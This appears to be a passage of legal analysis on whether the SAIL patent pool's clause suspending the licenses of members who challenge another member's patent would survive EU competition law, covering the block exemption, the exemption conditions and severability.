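The suspension clause may be SAIL's weakest point in Europe, because a member can lose its license for challenging another member's patent. The block exemption does not cover clauses that forbid such challenges, or clauses in a non-exclusive license that let the patent owner end the license if the licensee brings a challenge. The Commission reasons that licensees are usually best placed to recognize an invalid patent.

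SAIL's clause suspends the license rather than formally ending it, but it could be just as strong a deterrent. The Commission looks at how much the licensee would lose. In an ordinary license, the licensee would risk only its rights to the licensor's patents. Under SAIL, it apparently risks its rights to every member's patents, including some its models may depend on. The Commission also considers such clauses likely to restrict competition when they appear in a pool's contracts with its licensees.

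Members can reply that an invalid patent costs them nothing, because they already use it for free, and that companies outside SAIL can still challenge it. But those companies may lack the evidence. Suppose A charges outsiders for its scoring method, and B's engineers know of an old paper that describes the same method. B has no royalty to save by challenging the patent. If B gives the paper to an outsider that A is suing, A may call this material assistance and give notice of suspension.

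A restriction like this can still be lawful if it meets the four conditions for an exemption. Among other things, SAIL would have to show that owners would not have licensed their patents without the restriction. That seems plausible for a rule that lets an owner stop licensing its patents to a member that challenges them. It is harder to see why IBM and Meta would need that member to lose its license to their patents too.

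If a European court found the clause unlawful, it might strike out the clause and leave the rest of the agreement in force. A suspended member sued in Germany by another member could then argue that it had never lost its license.
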